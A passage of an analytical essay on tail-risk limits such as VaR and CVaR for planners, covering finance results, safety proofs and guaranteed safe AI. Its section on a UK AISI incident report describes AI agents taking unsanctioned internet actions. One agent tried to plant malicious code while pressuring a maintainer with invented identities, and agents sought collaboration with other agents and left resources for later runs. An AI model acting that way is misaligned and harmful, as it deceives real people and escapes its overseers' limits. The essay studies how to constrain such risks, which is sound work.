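These bounds hold for any policy, but a planner that maximises reward tends to find policies that use up whatever the limit allows. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) works out what a rational investor does under a VaR limit. The investor can buy any payoff that depends on the state of the market at a final date, but the probability of ending with wealth below some floor must be at most α.

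In an invented example, an investor starts with 100 units and maximises the average logarithm of final wealth, while keeping the probability of losing more than 10 units to at most 0.05.

| Market | Probability | Price today of 1 unit paid in that market | Loss without the limit | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.75 | 0.55 | −36.4 | −19.8 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.33 | 39.4 | 10 |
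| Crash | 0.05 | 0.12 | 58.3 | 63.4 |

To meet the limit, the investor has to secure 90 units for a poor market. This costs 29.7 instead of 20, which leaves less for the other two markets, including the crash. A crash has a probability of exactly 0.05, so the limit does not restrict how much the investor can lose in one. The VaR drops from 39.4 to 10, but the loss in a crash rises.

Basak and Shapiro prove that the investor always insures the moderately bad states in full and leaves the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, uninsured. The uninsured states are the same whatever the investor's preferences or wealth, because the worst states are the most expensive to insure for everyone. For a common family of utility functions and lognormal prices, they also prove that the expected loss in the worst states is at least as large as it would be without the limit. Shortly before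 the final date, if the market is close to the border between the insured and uninsured states, this investor may hold more shares than one without a limit, to gamble on ending above the floor.

Their remedy is to limit the expected loss below the floor, weighted by market prices, instead of the probability of falling below it. The investor then loses less in the worst states than with no limit. Basak and Shapiro report much the same conclusions without the price weights, when the limit applies to the expected excess over a fixed threshold, as in the CVaR formula.

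The proof assumes an investor who dislikes risk, a market that sells every payoff, and wealth that never falls below zero. Losses are therefore bounded, so the effect should carry over to machines with bounded costs. It requires moderate and extreme cases to draw on the same limited resource. For example, a stormwater operator who holds water upstream during moderate storms to protect a sewer may have less storage left in an extreme one. If extreme storms have a probability below α, a quantile limit gives the operator no reason to keep that storage free. If one precaution helps in both kinds of storm, the limit does not create this problem.

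The effect also depends on the way bad events arrive. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to the investor's market, the investor moved towards insuring against every loss, which reduced the problem.

### A trader under a CVaR limit

Doubling a loss hurts the investor in Basak and Shapiro's model more than twice as much. This isn't true of many people who take risks for an employer. A trader who brings down a bank loses their job and reputation, but would lose little more if the loss were ten times larger. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) model such a trader with Kahneman and Tversky's S-shaped utility, under which each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

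Suppose a trader values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x. The bank limits the CVaR of the trader's loss to 100 at α = 0.05. The trader sells a contract that almost always gains 10 but has a tiny probability of a large loss, and chooses the size of that loss so that the CVaR is exactly 100.

| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Average hurt to the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
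| 1 in 1,000 | 5,490 | 100 | 0.148 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 549,990 | 100 | 0.015 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,499,990 | 100 | 0.005 |

The gain is worth about 3.16 in each row. As the loss becomes rarer and larger, it almost stops mattering to the trader, and the CVaR does not change.

To finance the gain, the trader also has to sell protection against the worst markets for more than its average payout. A price of about 1.8 times the average payout is enough for a gain of 10. At 20 times (1/α), the trader can finance a gain of any size and keep the CVaR at 100. Armstrong and Brigo assume that the ratio of price to average payout grows without bound in the worst states, as it does in the standard Black–Scholes model of share prices when shares earn more than cash. They prove that the CVaR limit then doesn't lower the highest utility the trader can reach.

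Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, link the failure to positive homogeneity, the property that doubling a position doubles its risk. If a contract costs nothing, has a CVaR of zero or less and sometimes pays a gain, then a thousand copies also cost nothing and have a CVaR of zero or less. Föllmer and Weber questioned this scaling.

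Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting a measure that penalises large losses more than proportionally, such as the average squared loss. In the example, that average rises from about 30,000 in the table's first row to about 30 million in its last, so a fixed limit stops the trader. They show that such limits restrict the trader if the market's overpricing of bad states is not too extreme, a condition the Black–Scholes model meets.

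Another possible remedy is to reapply the CVaR limit throughout the trading period. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a risk manager continually computes the CVaR of the loss over a short window, assuming the trader's current position stays fixed. If the trader can hold only shares and cash, this caps the size of the position unless the shares offer an implausibly high return for their risk. With no interest, a window of ten trading days and α = 0.025, the cap applies to any share whose yearly excess return is less than about 12 times its standard deviation. A trader who can also deal in options can still get around the limit by continually replacing one short-lived risky option with another, each of which passes the check.

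The theorem about static CVaR limits assumes that losses have no upper bound. If a run can't cost more than U, the probability of the worst outcome is at most αd/U for any policy that meets the limit. But the limit can still lead a planner to accept rare disasters. A planner that maximises reward under a CVaR limit considers cost only through that limit, so in this respect it resembles Armstrong and Brigo's trader. For the original robot, with d = 25 and U = 1,000, the CVaR is exactly 25 if the robot spends 25 steps in hazards in one run out of ten, or if it spends all 1,000 steps there in one run out of 400. If the policy with the rare disasters earns slightly more reward, the planner will choose it.

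That could easily happen, because skipping a precaution often saves a little time in every run and causes serious harm in very few. A second limit, on the average of C², would separate the two policies, because that average is 62.5 for the policy with frequent small violations and 2,500 for the one with rare large violations.

### What the cost function counts

A tail limit applies only to the harms that the cost function records. The *Incident Report* (August 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example, although nobody had set a tail limit there. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a simulated computer network to break into. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off.

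In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI also lists a behaviour that was far milder in itself, in which an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents.

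Suppose that every unsanctioned action has a cost of 1. The 122 runs contain 19 such actions, so the mean cost is about 0.16 per run. All 19 occurred in 10 runs, which fall within the worst tenth of the sample (12.2 runs), so the average cost in that tenth is 19/12.2, or about 1.56. This meets a CVaR budget of 2. The sample also meets a limit that allows unsanctioned actions in a tenth of runs, since 10 out of 122 is 8.2%. If one of the 19 actions has a cost of 1,000 instead, the average of the worst tenth rises to about 83, and with a cost of 100,000 it rises to about 8,200. The cost assigned to that one action therefore decides whether the system meets the CVaR budget.

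A designer can set an event's weight according to how much probability they tolerate, because under a CVaR limit an event with weight W can have a probability of at most αd/W. A designer who can't say how many trivial violations equal one grave act may still be able to say that the grave act should happen at most once in a billion runs, and can calculate the weight from that. It is often simpler to give the grave act its own limit. The expected number of such acts is a sum over steps, so ordinary constrained planning can handle it, and reducing trivial violations then no longer allows more grave ones.

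Engineers in some fields already measure severity. Wang and Chapman give the example of road networks in which vehicles must avoid collisions but should minimise the passengers' acceleration if a collision is unavoidable. Counting collisions would give a scraped bumper and a fatal crash the same weight.

A cost based on outcomes would have missed the AISI agents' most serious act. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, because a maintainer read the code and rejected it. AISI instead assessed each action for its potential to cause harm, and it notes that several came close to succeeding. Potential harm is the better basis for a limit when the safeguard that worked lies outside the system, since the next maintainer may be less careful.

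Step costs can also miss acts that are harmful only in combination. Opening an account on a software site, reading about a project's maintainer and posting a comment are all ordinary actions, and the harm came from combining them to deceive someone. A cost function can capture this only if the state records enough of the agent's past and the designer thought of the combination beforehand. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. A cost function written before the test might well have assigned no cost to this deception. The most serious sequence in the incident would then have had a total cost of zero and counted as a clean run under any limit on total cost.

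### What counts as one trajectory

A designer can also infer little about a year of operation from a limit on a single run without adding the runs together. Because CVaR is subadditive, if each of N runs has a CVaR of at most d, the total over all N has a CVaR of at most Nd, however the runs depend on one another.

Suppose each run costs 1,000 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.05 its CVaR is 200, so the CVaR of the total over 100 runs is at most 20,000. If the runs are independent, the CVaR of the total is about 3,450, because 100 failures almost never coincide. If a shared fault makes all the runs fail together, the total is 100,000 with probability 0.01 and its CVaR is exactly 20,000.

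No such bound exists for quantiles, since the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. At α = 0.05, each run has a VaR of zero, so the VaRs of 100 independent runs sum to zero. But the probability of at least one failure in those runs is 63%, and the VaR of their total cost is 3,000. Showing that the VaR is zero every day therefore doesn't limit the VaR for the year.

The CVaR bound requires every run to meet the limit under the conditions it actually faces. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A later run therefore started from a different situation, with a different distribution of costs, even though the task was the same. AISI also reports that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. When runs affect one another like this, it makes more sense to treat the whole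 evaluation as one trajectory with a single budget.

A designer can make a system look safer by dividing its work into shorter tasks. If the designer splits a 1,000-step task into ten 100-step tasks and keeps a CVaR limit of 25 on each, the combined limit for the same work rises to 250.

### How wrong the model may be

The bound αd/M applies to the model's probabilities. By the dual form of CVaR, the mean cost stays within d even if the model understates the probability of some runs by a factor of up to 1/α, which Godbout and Durand call the perturbation budget. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a cost of at least M is then at most d/M. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, a proof allows up to 25 fires in a million runs instead of 2.5. If the model understates no run's probability by more than a factor of 3, the limit is 7.5 fires.

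The factor of 10 applies to the probability of a whole trajectory, which is a product over its steps. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.23% in the same direction at every step multiplies that product by about 10. The guarantee is therefore more useful against a single misjudged event than against a small, persistent bias. For example, it covers the error if the model gives a brake failure a probability of one in a million and the true figure is one in 100,000, but it may not if the real floor has slightly less friction than the model at every step.

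One can bound the errors at each step instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theory of MDPs whose transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set, with the planner preparing for the worst case in that set. If an adversary can choose the probabilities at each state independently of its choices at other states, dynamic programming works again. But an adversary who may raise any transition probability by a factor of 1.01 at every step can make a 1,000-step trajectory about 21,000 times as likely. This is the same as planning with nested CVaR at α = 1/1.01, so nested CVaR can be very pessimistic over a long run even when the tail mass at each step is about 0.99.

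Neither a factor of 10 per trajectory nor 1% per step covers an event to which the model gives probability zero. Designers can account for such events by estimating how likely the model is to be incomplete. Suppose they are 99.9% sure that it is complete, and think that if it is not, an omitted fault starts a fire in one run out of a hundred. The overall probability of such a fire is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per run. That is four times the proven bound, so tightening the proof further would do little to reduce the total risk. The doubt about the model applies to all runs, so a long record of safe operation can reduce it, but further computation with the same model cannot.

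### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The same division between a proof and its assumptions is central to a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define such a system by a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system affects its environment.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
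- A verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One accepted form of guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. A CVaR proof for an MDP fits this scheme. The transition probabilities are the world model, and the cost function together with d and α is the specification. The certificate is a single threshold η with F(η) ≤ d, which a verifier can check. The upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe is αd/M.

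Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be incomplete, and its level of detail can depend on the specification and on where the system operates. But it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. In an MDP, this could mean replacing an uncertain probability with a range, or letting an adversary decide whether a component fails, so that the failure no longer has probability zero.

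In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the proposal with the physical modelling that structural engineers use to estimate tolerances in buildings and bridges, and doubts that real-world examples of the proposed kind of proof are easy to find.

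In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent of provably safe AI agrees with most of Dickson's specific points and accepts that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he thinks past experience is a poor guide, because he expects the next decade to bring much more powerful adversaries and AI systems with much greater mathematical ability. One of Dalrymple's co-authors, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, blames an influential 1979 attack on program verification for setting computer science back by decades.

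These replies address how much effort proofs take and whether people will attempt them. They do not answer Hatfield-Dodds's point about whether the model matches the world, and AI that is better at mathematics would not by itself make it match. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that keeps AI systems from exploiting it. In AISI's incident, a world model used to bound the probability that malicious code enters a public project would have had to cover how a maintainer responds to pressure from several invented people.

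*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) also uses "world model" in another sense, for the internal representation of the world that an AI system may have. A system can predict well with such a representation without stating any assumptions that an engineer could check, and a proof needs checkable assumptions.

For a hospital robot or a drainage network, Hatfield-Dodds's objection is serious but manageable. Engineers can measure slip rates and rainfall, compare the model's forecasts with records, and add a safety margin. A proof then has an advantage over threat modelling alone, because it covers combinations of known hazards that nobody thought to list. For an agent on the open internet, no current model gives credible probabilities for what other people and programs will do, so I think the critics are right that a bound such as 2.5 in a million would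 mean very little.

Designers can sometimes change the system so that a simpler model becomes true. After the incident, AISI said it would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber tests and would have to justify internet access for each test, instead of leaving access open by default. If an agent can reach only a simulated network, the world model can leave out maintainers and their psychology, as long as the barrier holds. The model also has to include the probability that the barrier fails. That probability should be estimated from attempts to break the barrier, because an agent searching for a way through may cause failures at a different rate than random faults do.
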